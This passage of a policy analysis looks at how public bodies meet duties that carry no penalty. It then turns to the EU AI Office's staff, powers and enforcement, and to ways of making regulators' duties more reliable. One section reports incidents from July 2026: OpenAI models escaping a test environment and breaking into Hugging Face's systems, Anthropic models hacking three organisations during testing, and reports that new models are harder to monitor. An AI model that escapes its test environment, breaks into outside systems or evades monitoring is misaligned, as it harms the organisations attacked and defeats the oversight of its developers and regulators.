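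Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, recall the Tellico Dam, a project of the Tennessee Valley Authority. This federal power and development agency resisted federal environmental laws and lost repeatedly in court, and then Congress exempted the dam. The Digital Omnibus is similar in one respect. Governments that had not opened their AI sandboxes sat in the Council that voted to give them another year, though firms also lobbied for later deadlines.

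Konisky and Teodoro tested the idea on two American laws that apply to both public and private operators. For the Clean Air Act, they compared about 4,100 public and private power plants and hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities, nine tenths of them public, from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for factors including the operator's size, earlier breaches, the state, and the income and population of the surrounding county.

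| Outcome | Public operators compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of air pollution rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of health standards for drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water, report results or inform the public | 29% more | Yes |
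| Any sanction for an air pollution breach | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for an air pollution breach | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water breach | 3% less likely | No |

The gap is widest for testing and reporting. A utility with poor source water can breach health standards through no fault of its own, but its managers control testing and reporting. Konisky and Teodoro attribute the gap to politics. A private utility can usually pass its costs on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade elected politicians to raise charges. Regulators are also reluctant to fine another public body, which may win on appeal, particularly since the same public pays the fine.

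The study shows a gap in compliance between public and private operators but does not directly test these explanations. Public hospitals may also treat poorer patients on tighter budgets, which county averages capture only roughly. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included every type of large air polluter. Regulators can fine the public operators in the study, yet these operators still break the rules more often than private ones. A ministry facing the same fine as a company therefore may not comply as well.

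### Five predictions

These arguments suggest five features that should make a duty without a penalty more likely to succeed.

| Feature of the duty | Why it should help |
|---|---|
| It costs little | A public body gains little by ignoring it |
| It sets a precise task and date | Officials can't misread it, and others can prove a breach |
| Outsiders can see the result | Publicity embarrasses latecomers |
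| The body that owes it controls the money | It doesn't have to win a fight over the budget first |
| Someone can complain with legal effect | Neglect has a price even without a fine |

The difference in the resources each duty requires explains the widest gap in the AI Act's record. Every country delivered its list of rights bodies, but most had not finished appointing their AI authorities by mid-June 2026. Easy duties also go unmet. British departments had only to fill in a form for each algorithmic tool, and 11 months after this became compulsory the register held 33 records. Chayes and Chayes describe states' record on filing the reports that treaties require as generally disappointing, and the common explanation is that reports are a low priority or officials lack the capacity to write them.

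Spain is an exception in the other direction, since it opened a sandbox, one of the Act's more demanding tasks, long before the deadline. Downs and colleagues could answer that the duty was shallow for Spain, which had set up its AI agency before the Act became law. That may be right, but if "cost" covers every obstacle, whatever a government neglects will count as costly. The prediction is useful only if cost can be checked in advance, for example by whether a duty requires a new law or new staff.

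Setting a precise deadline for a duty does less to get it met than is commonly believed. The Commission missed the exact date for its guidelines on high-risk systems, but it promptly issued its guidelines on banned practices, which had no deadline. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency missed the deadlines for almost all of 200 duties under the Clean Air Act.

States' duties towards data protection authorities suggest that being able to prove a breach from a public document matters more than precise wording. "Complete independence" is hardly more precise than "necessary" resources. Yet the Commission has sued three states over independence, usually with a law as the evidence, and apparently none over resources.

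One American case suggests a sixth feature, which is whether the person who sets the duty can dismiss the official responsible for meeting it. OMB missed Congress's deadline for guidance on agencies' use of AI by 29 months, but met President Biden's deadline for largely the same guidance to the day. Both deadlines were precise and neither carried a legal penalty, but the president appoints OMB's director and can dismiss them. OMB had also had longer to think about the subject by then, so the president's authority may not be the only reason. Still, officials may care more about what their boss can do to them than about whether the law sets a penalty.

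There is better evidence that public bodies meet duties when others can see whether they have done so. The British government published 14 records within weeks of a critical newspaper report, and several American agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after researchers counted the agencies without one. The EU's backlog of late national laws shrank by almost nine tenths while a ranking was published, before the Court could fine a state for a late law in the first case brought over it.

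But the missing AI authorities were just as visible, and two thirds of the countries were still late ten months after the deadline, despite published counts and an open letter. Publicity probably works best when only a few governments are late, since one of 18 latecomers has little reason to feel embarrassed. It also improves mainly what the public can see, so an agency can fill in every column of an inventory without making a system any safer.

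Some public bodies neglect a duty because they lack the money to meet it, and others because they won't spend money they control. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to respond to every complaint, but some can't do so on the budgets their governments set. This kind of breach fits the management view, and fining the authority would only make it worse. The governments have less of an excuse, since they have a duty to fund the authorities and control the money. Lithuania granted its authority fewer than half of the extra posts that the justice ministry's own auditors had found necessary. The enforcement view fits this case better, because the state knew what the duty required and was unwilling to pay for the rest of the posts.

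The effect of the right to complain is easiest to isolate in data protection, because the same authorities handle complaints and run their own investigations, with the same budgets and under the same law. Most short-staffed authorities put complaints first, because people can sue over them, and cut back on their own investigations, which nobody can easily force them to carry out.

But a right to complain works only if people know that something is wrong. Job candidates in New York City rarely learn that software has rejected them, so they hardly ever complain. The right must also have legal force, and Brave's did not when it complained to the Commission about the funding of data protection authorities. Even a right to sue doesn't guarantee that regulators act on time, since they missed deadlines under the Clean Air Act that almost anyone could have sued over.

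### What the comparison can't show

The five features tend to occur together. Every country met the duty to list rights bodies, but that duty was cheap, precise and easy to check, so we can't tell which of these features mattered. Separating their effects would take dozens of duties that differ in one feature at a time, and only the choice between complaints and investigations comes close to that kind of comparison.

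The AI Act's record is also short. Its deadline for appointing authorities passed in August 2025, and an election or a full parliamentary calendar since then can make a willing government look negligent. Denmark's second AI bill, for instance, was lost because of an election, so its failure is weak evidence about how seriously Danish officials take the law.

Duties that carry a penalty don't offer a clean comparison either. Companies' duties under the AI Act involve different tasks, done by people who answer to shareholders. Governments can be fined fairly quickly for failing to write a directive into national law, but they miss most of those deadlines too. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway do about as well without any risk of fines, but three small, rich countries are a weak basis for a general rule.

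Larger studies haven't settled the matter either. Angelova, Dannwolf and Koenig (2012) compared the findings of earlier research on EU compliance because existing reviews sometimes contradicted each other. Hartlapp and Falkner (2008) attribute part of the problem to the data and to the difficulty of choosing a good measure of compliance. Most of the research also focuses on whether national law conforms to EU law, which critics say gives an incomplete picture of what happens in practice, as Thomann and Sager note in *Moving beyond legal compliance*. The picture of the AI Act in practice is also incomplete so far, because outsiders can count authorities much more easily than they can judge their work.

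It is also too easy to find a feature that fits once the outcome is known, so two duties that fall due on 2 August 2027 offer a fairer test. By that day every EU country must have a sandbox in operation, which is expensive and public. It must also send the Commission its second report on the money and staff of its AI authorities, which costs little and whose absence few outsiders would notice. If cost matters most, the reports should arrive on time and many sandboxes should be late. If publicity matters more, the sandboxes should be on time and many reports should be late.

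## How much capacity to oversee AI do regulators have?

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models. A few days earlier, the unit in its AI Office that evaluates those models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Since then the Office has sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but it does not appear to have fined any of them. National authorities have far more companies to supervise, and most of these authorities started late.

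### Staff at the AI Office

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office seems to have needed about two more years to reach that number. About half a year before the first rules for general-purpose models applied in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in the European Business Review that the Office had around 85 staff, some 30 of them working on the AI Act. By May 2025 it had 100 posts and planned to have 140 by the end of the year, according to Euronews (2025).

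The best official figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Some time before August 2026, she said the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). She was answering a Polish member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

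The total is a poor guide to how many people oversee AI companies. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists six units. Four cover robotics research, innovation policy, health and AI for social purposes, which leaves the AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit to do most of the enforcement. The small gap between 36 and "over 40" may come from counting vacancies or contractors differently. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that The New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 people in September.

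The Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. They may be among the 53 people the Office wanted to hire to centralise enforcement and run its own sandbox (MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). But applications for about 40 contract posts closed only on 8 September 2026, according to Nair (2026), in *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown*, on a news site that appears to use AI reporters. If these are the same posts, none of the new staff were there when the powers began. EU hiring takes several months, so many of them may not start until 2027.

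### Pay, money and the British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the obvious comparison. The EU staff numbers in the table come from Virkkunen, and the other figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025).

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 (2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
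| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so in the safety unit, plus some elsewhere | About 90 |
| Initial money | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical jobs |
| Enforces a law on AI models | Yes | No |

The British institute had about two and a half times as much money. The comparison is rough, because the two sums may cover different periods and the British staff figures are a year older. Even so, the institute, which cannot issue fines, probably had at least twice as many technical experts as the unit that has to determine whether a company should be fined.

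Pay is one reason the AI Office has trouble recruiting. Its recent posts offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, which is high by the standards of most European employers, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million. Britain cannot match that either, but its institute may pay more than the usual civil service rates. The Office also has to recruit from EU citizens and is under informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited for an answer, and at least two members of the Office moved to the British institute in 2025.

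In autumn 2025, the AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, who is supposed to guide the testing of models. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The Commission has since filled that post, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Some of the shortage goes back to decisions made before the Office opened. In early 2024 Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked the Commission how it would fund the Office and whether the Office would have enough staff. The Commission answered that it wasn't counting on extra money in the EU's 2021–2027 budget, according to Euronews (2024). The Office would therefore depend on money moved from elsewhere. Its new legal right to "adequate resources" may not help much, since a shortfall would be as hard to prove in court as one at a data protection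 authority.

### What the Office has done with its powers

The EU's AI Office has four main powers over makers of general-purpose models, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and get access to a model to evaluate it under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can require a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

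A lawyer can draft a request for information in a few days and send it to 30 companies at once. An evaluation needs engineers who can draw out a model's capabilities, computers to run it on and a secure place to test it. To defend a recall in court, the Commission would need the results of such tests. Its powers become harder to use as they become more severe, so an understaffed office will tend to rely on requests for information.

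Before August 2026 the Office relied mainly on informal "compliance dialogues" with companies. It planned to continue them and to use its formal powers where talking was not enough. On 24 August, three weeks after those powers began, it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in the EU, says the requests are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Companies whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for risk of large-scale harm, had to answer additional questions. Nair counts more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and describes two sets of questions, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency.

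The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build products on other companies' models. It can use these channels to learn, with few resources, things that a company leaves out of its answers. But few people outside the companies can see what happens in their test labs.

Two incidents in July 2026 showed how much the Office depends on what companies disclose. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

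In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents, after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

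The Office took almost three months to get from the first incident to these questions becoming public. That is quick compared with an infringement case, but slow for an incident in which software attacked another company's systems.

The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, and both companies' models broke out during tests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. If the exemption applies, the Office could not fine the companies under the Act for what happened in their labs, even with more staff. The argument for an exemption would be weaker for any model already on the market.

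### Checking what companies say

In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarises. Two members of the European Parliament signed it, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties on makers of advanced models rely on the companies' own declarations. They argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model did in a safety test.

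Suppose a company reports that its new model failed to break into a test network in 200 attempts. The Office can ask for the records of all 200, and its lawyers can check that the report covers everything the law requires. But they can't tell from the records whether the company's engineers tried hard enough. With a better-designed test, the model might have broken in on the tenth attempt. To find out, the Office would have to run the test itself or pay someone else to do it. The threat of a fine for a false answer is also much weaker if nobody can show that the answer is false.

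The signatories want stricter oversight of AI, so they have reason to stress the gaps. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines, which suggests they knew of no case in which the Office had gone beyond asking questions. Article 92 gives the Office the legal power to run evaluations, so it mainly lacks people and equipment.

The EU's AI Office has planned to hire outside contractors to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models, and prepared a tender worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). Contractors can run tests, but the Office still needs its own experts to choose the tests and to notice when a result looks wrong.

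### What is known about the national authorities

The AI Act's tool for measuring national capacity is the report that Article 70(6) requires from each government on its authorities' money and staff. Hardly any country had finished appointing its authorities when the first reports were due in August 2025, so most governments that reported on time could only have described plans. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, so a government can meet this duty without letting its parliament or the public see whether its regulators have enough staff.

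Even a published headcount would be hard to interpret, because most countries are adding AI to the work of existing regulators, whose employees also license radio spectrum or inspect medicines. Finland's supervisors include its energy authority and its medicines agency. Under the Dutch draft law, the central bank and the financial markets regulator would also supervise AI, and the data protection authority, which already has a heavy caseload, would help coordinate the work. It would be more useful to know how many people spend their time on the AI Act and how many of them can test an AI system.

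Spreading technical staff across many regulators makes them less effective, which a national headcount would not show. If Ireland hired 15 machine learning engineers and gave one to each of its 15 market surveillance authorities, each engineer would work alone, with nobody to check their conclusions or cover their holidays. A shared team of five could probably do more.

The law also requires authorities to act independently and without bias, and some countries have made that harder for their authorities. In Hungary the market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development, whose job is presumably to help companies grow. A ministry like that might be reluctant to use its powers even if it had plenty of staff.

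### How many systems could a team examine?

The number of systems a team can examine in a year depends on four things:

Examinations per year = staff × working days × share of time spent on examinations ÷ person-days per examination

We assume that each person works 200 days a year and spends half of them on examinations and the rest on guidance, complaints, meetings and court cases. We also assume that a quick check, in which someone reads the company's documents and asks a few questions, takes ten person-days. A full examination, in which staff test the system, hear the company's reply and write a decision that would survive an appeal, takes 100. These are guesses chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and the real figures will vary a lot between a chatbot and a surgical robot.

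| Team | Person-days available | Quick checks a year | Or full examinations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 10 people | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 40 people | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |

In a country with 1,000 high-risk systems on the market, a team of ten would need ten years to give each system a quick check and 100 years to examine them all fully. Even if a full examination took only 50 person-days, the team would need 50 years. Under any plausible assumption, most systems will never get a full examination.

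Quick checks are a weak substitute for thorough investigation. State auditors who reviewed New York City's enforcement of its hiring law found many possible breaches that the city's staff had missed.

The invented incident with the emergency-call software would be harder still. The authority would have seven days, or about five working days, and a full examination in that time would take 20 people working on nothing else. A team of ten that dropped all its other work could get halfway. The law doesn't require a finished examination by the seventh day, and the authority could stop the software's use as a precaution. But officials who can't explain the fault will hesitate to switch off a system that ambulances depend on, and they may lose if the company appeals.

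The same calculation gives a better result for the AI Office, because only a few dozen companies make general-purpose models. Its 36 evaluators would have 3,600 person-days a year, or 120 for each of 30 companies. Evaluating a leading model would take much longer than evaluating an ordinary product. If each evaluation took 500 person-days (five people for about five months), the unit could evaluate seven models a year, or 14 with the 38 recruits. That would be enough to reach every important company every year or two.

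Companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a five-month evaluation may finish after the model has been superseded. To finish in time, the unit would have to put far more people on each evaluation, and so do fewer of them, or start before release, when the Act's exemption for testing may hinder it.

In September 2026, eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Voss wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units, and told Politico in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. On the assumptions above, 160 evaluators could examine 32 models a year, roughly one for each company that received questions in August.

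### Why the headcounts may understate capacity

Regulators don't need to examine everything. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, and most people still file honestly because the audits are unpredictable and the penalties are severe. A fine of 3% of turnover is large enough to deter AI companies in the same way, as long as they believe they could face a serious examination. AI Founders expects enforcement by 36 people to be selective and driven by complaints, which is how most regulators work.

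Sector regulators also have knowledge that an AI specialist lacks. A medicines agency has spent decades judging whether devices are safe for patients, and a financial supervisor knows how banks hide losses. To oversee AI inside a medical device, the agency may need one or two engineers rather than a new department. This argument is strongest for regulated products. It is weaker for software that ranks job applicants, because many countries have no regulator for such software that is used to testing products before sale.

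Countries and the Commission can also share experts. The AI Act set up a Scientific Panel of independent experts, through which the AI Office can commission evaluations of models. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's cybersecurity staff, and Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Sharing makes sense when experts are scarce, since 27 countries could hardly each hire a team that understands the latest models. But panel members don't make the decisions, and a small authority still needs someone who knows enough to ask them the right questions.

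The third argument is that central supervision makes weak national authorities matter less. The Digital Omnibus strengthened the AI Office's powers (The EU AI Act Newsletter, 2026), so the Office in Brussels may now supervise a chatbot used in a country that has no AI authority. This gives the same small Office more to supervise, and some of the extra posts are for that work.

Central supervision is not automatic either. In the first Council draft of the amendment, the Office had to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion. The second draft only gave it the option to do so, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Later drafts may have changed this again. An option helps a short-staffed office concentrate on the worst cases, but it also means that the Office breaches no duty when it has no time for a case.

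National authorities still supervise much of the high-risk market. If a small firm builds recruitment software on another company's model, the authority in the firm's own country supervises it. A job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects depends on that authority existing and having an engineer, however large the team in Brussels is.

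## What would make regulators' duties more reliable?

Faster fines would probably help most with duties that a court can check from a public record, such as appointing an authority. They would do little where an authority exists but has no engineers. Charging companies fees and setting a legal minimum number of staff look more promising for that problem, and complainants can enforce time limits in individual cases. A public body could still comply on paper under any of these designs and change very little.

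### Faster fines for governments

Extending the Article 260(3) shortcut from late transposition of directives to breaches of regulations such as the AI Act would require a treaty change. Every member state would have to ratify it, including those that usually transpose directives late.

Lawmakers could get much the same result by putting companies' duties in a regulation and governments' duties in a directive. The EU did something similar in 2019, when a directive required states to give their competition authorities enough qualified staff and money. But the shortcut covers only a failure to notify national laws. A government that wrote the staffing requirement into national law and then hired nobody would still face the slow procedure.

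Judging by the NIS2 directive, a similar threat over AI authorities might have shortened the delays, but it would probably not have prevented them.

Taxpayers would pay these fines. The regulator might lose money too, because a finance ministry might well look for savings first in the ministry that caused the fine. Under the shortcut, the imagined country that was 18 months late would have owed about €3.3 million. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the average cost of a contract employee at €126,839 a year, so the fine would have paid for about 26 inspectors for a year.

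If the threat of a fine works, no state pays it, and appointing an authority on time usually costs less than the fine. If a state does pay, it would be better to hold the money and release it to the new authority once it exists. EU law has no such arrangement. The closest is the pandemic recovery fund, which since 2021 has paid governments only after they reach agreed milestones, many of them new laws. The European Court of Auditors has criticised these milestones for recording what governments did rather than what it achieved.

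### A central body steps in

A law could also say that if a country has no AI authority by the deadline, the AI Office supervises its companies until the country appoints one. The country's residents would then have a supervisor whether or not their government complied.

The United States has tried a federal backstop on a large scale. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 invited each state to set up an online marketplace for health insurance and required the federal government to run one for any state that didn't. By 2015, 16 states and the District of Columbia had their own, and the other 34 states relied on the federal government. People in those 34 states could still buy insurance, so the backstop served its purpose. But it became the normal arrangement, partly because some states opposed the law and partly because it saved them the work. A backstop can also fail to be ready on time, as the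 federal website barely functioned when it opened in October 2013.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise in every country, including those that appointed their authorities on time, so the transfer is not a default that takes effect only when a country misses the deadline. AKOS, Slovenia's telecoms regulator, notes that national authorities still supervise some exceptions.

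The main worry about a takeover is that the AI Office is itself short of evaluators and belongs to the Commission, which is also a political institution. *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that the Commission can't be both a political body and a credible watchdog. It points out that in August 2025 President Trump threatened to sanction EU officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. Küsters, in *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, found that formal decisions under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, fell by 37% after Trump's inauguration, although overall enforcement activity rose by 18%. Some of that fall may be due to timing, since a new law produces a burst of decisions about whom it covers. But when a single body does all the enforcement, a company that wants less of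 it has only one body to pressure. Kollnig (2023), in *Priorities for more effective tech regulation*, observed that the Commission had replaced Ireland as the single point of failure.

An independent agency would be less exposed. *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports one such proposal. Bruegel (2026) assessed the idea law by law and recommended an independent agency for the Digital Services Act, but judged it currently unsuitable for the AI Act. For now, the Commission would therefore have to be the backstop for AI, which would still be an improvement for people in countries without an AI authority. The EU could charge governments for this work to discourage them from leaving it to the Commission permanently.

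A takeover can't fix underfunding, because a regulator with two radio lawyers counts as an authority and the default would never start.

### Fees on the companies

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. Each year the Commission estimates the next year's supervision costs and divides them among the services according to their monthly users in the EU. Under the European Commission's (2023) draft rules, no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. A company with a profit of €2 billion pays at most €1 million, and one that made a loss pays nothing.

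The fees have brought in money reliably. According to the European Commission, every company paid its share of the €54.8 million for 2026 by the deadline. The Commission expected supervision to cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because 80 new employees arrived later than planned. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. Even so, the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff worked on supervising these companies in 2025, almost four times as many as the AI Office had evaluating models in summer 2026. The Commission also sent the companies more than 80 requests for information in 2025 and imposed its first fine under the Act.

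Companies have fought the fees in court while paying them. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions setting the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions when it should have adopted it as a general rule in a delegated act. But the court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments become final so that the Commission could correct the procedure. The court did not decide whether the Commission may rely on other companies' estimates of user numbers (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). Both judgments are under appeal. By March 2026 there were 11 pending cases, and the later ones also challenge the use of a whole group's profits (MLex, 2026, *Big tech's action to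 contest DSA supervisory fee*).

The AI Act has no general fee like this. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have had companies pay for pre-market checks of some high-risk systems (Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*), but a charge for a particular test does not fund permanent staff. At the Commission's own average costs, the 160 evaluators that eight think tanks asked for would cost between €20 million a year if they were all contract staff and €38 million if they were all officials, not counting computing. The platforms already pay more than that. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines, as Peers notes, so OpenAI is now subject to the platform fee, but that money can only pay for work under the Digital Services Act. A fee capped according to profit would also raise little from AI developers that are still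 losing money, so an AI fee would need a different basis, such as revenue or the computing power used in training.

### Fees tied to performance

In the late 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 29 months to review a new medicine, according to the industry association BIO (2026). A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies for reviews, and in exchange it committed to targets. The best known is to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months. The agency collected $1.458 billion in net fees in the 2025 financial year (FDA). Fees covered about three quarters of the programme's costs in 2023, according to the Alliance for Patient Access' *FDA User Fee Programs* (2025).

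The agency isn't fined for missing its review-time targets, yet it largely meets them. Silverman (2026) reports in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* that median review times matched the targets in 2025 too. One reason is that the agency's power to charge fees expires every five years, next in September 2027, and an agency that was often late would struggle to persuade companies and Congress to renew it. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement in review times came from the targets rather than the extra staff.

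The drawback is that the companies help to write the targets. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026) lists people from Pfizer, Vertex and the two main trade associations among the participants in a January 2026 meeting. Consumer groups had their own meetings, and at the one in April 2026 they heard an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about public health outcomes and transparency (FDA (2026)). An agency that gets most of its review budget from company fees has a reason to care about speed, which is what companies want.

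Defenders can answer that the minutes are public, Congress has to approve the deal, and the standard of evidence for approving a drug isn't negotiable. The bigger obstacle to copying this for AI is that an AI company can usually sell without asking anyone, and it gains nothing from a faster investigation into its own product. A drug company will pay for faster decisions because it can't sell until the FDA decides. Performance fees would suit sandboxes, where firms want an exit report, much better than inspections. For inspections, the European model is safer because the Commission sets the fee and companies have no say in what it investigates.

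### A number instead of "adequate"

Lawmakers could replace the AI Act's requirement for "adequate" resources with a formula. For example, each country could be required to have at least five full-time technical experts, plus one for every two million inhabitants. Malta would need five and Germany about 47. The two radio lawyers would immediately fall short of this requirement, and the Commission could prove the breach with a staff list.

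The American drug programme has a working mechanism of this kind for funding. The FDA may collect fees from drug companies only if Congress keeps its own funding of the agency at a set baseline, a rule that the American Action Forum calls a "trigger". If Congress cut that funding too far, the agency would lose the fees as well, so Congress has a strong reason not to cut it.

Numerical targets can also work without legal consequences for missing them, as NATO's guideline that members spend 2% of GDP on defence suggests. Three members met it in 2014, and NATO expected every member with armed forces to meet it in 2025. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine and American pressure explain much of the increase, and spending barely changed in many countries for years after they agreed to the target.

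Finance ministries may treat a minimum as the right amount. A country with an unusually large AI industry could meet the formula and still have far too few inspectors. FRA recommends independent reviews of data protection authorities' workload. Combining such reviews with the formula would deal with most of this problem, because the reviews would show when a country needs more than the minimum a court can enforce.

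FRA also wants authorities to have their own line in the state budget. Some officials it interviewed worried about authorities whose budgets need approval from a ministry that runs large databases of personal data and so has an interest in light supervision. A separate line doesn't add money, but it lets parliament and journalists see a cut. Publicity may not be enough to stop a cut, since the one planned in Baden-Württemberg is already public and the authority's head has protested loudly.

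### Deadlines that complainants can use

The EU has already written time limits for regulators into law, in Regulation 2025/2518 on GDPR procedure. According to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*, the regulation applies from 2 April 2027, and only to complaints and investigations that involve more than one country.

These are the main limits in the final text, published by the Council of the European Union (2025):

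| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Reject an incomplete complaint | 2 weeks |
| Pass the complaint to the lead authority, usually in the country where the company has its EU base | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that the case is its own | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority sends the others a draft decision | 15 months, or 12 in simple cases |
| Extension for complex cases | Once, up to 12 months |

Suppose someone complains on 3 May 2027 and every authority uses all the time it has. The lead authority would confirm the case on 26 July 2027, and its draft decision would be due on 26 October 2028, or on 26 October 2029 with the extension. The later date is nearly two and a half years after the complaint, and the other authorities would still have to comment. That is slow, but the Swedish authority took more than four years over the complaint about Spotify.

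A late decision remains valid under Article 14, which makes sense, because otherwise a company could escape a fine whenever the regulator was slow. The regulation creates no new right to sue, but it changes the existing right to sue an authority that doesn't handle a complaint. Under Article 15, the court must consider whether the authority missed its time limits, so a complainant can point to a date instead of arguing about what counts as a reasonable time.

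Under Article 12, if the lead authority extends its deadline, an authority in another country can put on record that people there need protection. If the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, the other authority may take provisional measures on its own territory without the usual need to prove that the matter is urgent.

After negotiators agreed the deal in 2025, EDRi called the deadline a "meaningful step forward" in *A missed opportunity for enforcement*, but feared that authorities could settle cases early without hearing the people affected. The final text gives complainants four weeks to object to an early settlement.

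An enforceable deadline adds work without adding staff. Some officials told FRA that defending their authorities in court over slow replies was already costly. Stronger deadlines for complaints would also pull more staff away from the investigations that authorities start themselves. The regulation offers some relief through early settlements and a shorter procedure for simple cases. Still, governments would be wise to fund the authorities first. The AI Act could use a similar deadline for complaints to market surveillance authorities, which currently have none. But in a country with two inspectors, it would mainly lead to lawsuits that the regulator loses.

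### A watchdog for public bodies

Britain created a regulator of public bodies after it left the EU and lost the European Commission's supervision of its environmental law. The Office for Environmental Protection, set up under the Environment Act 2021, covers England and Northern Ireland. It can investigate ministers, councils and regulators after a complaint or on its own initiative. If it finds a serious breach, it can issue a decision notice setting out what the body should do, and then take the body to the High Court, but it can't impose fines.

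In its best-known case, the Office for Environmental Protection began investigating in June 2022 how the environment ministry, the Environment Agency and the water regulator Ofwat were controlling discharges from overflowing sewers. It took two and a half years to find, in December 2024, that all three had failed to comply with the law. All three bodies existed, had powers and were issuing permits or guidance, so the finding concerned how they carried out their duties, a question few infringement cases reach.

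The Office also reports to Parliament every year on the government's environmental targets. It judged the government largely on track for four of 40 targets in its January 2024 report and nine of 43 a year later. The government must respond to these reports, but it can disagree with them.

Critics point out that ministers appoint the Office's chair and set its budget, and that it brought no enforcement case of its own to the High Court in its first three years. The Environment Act only requires the minister to provide as much money as the minister considers "reasonably sufficient". Similar wording has let governments underfund data protection authorities. One useful safeguard in the Act is that the Office must say in its annual accounts whether it thinks the money was enough.

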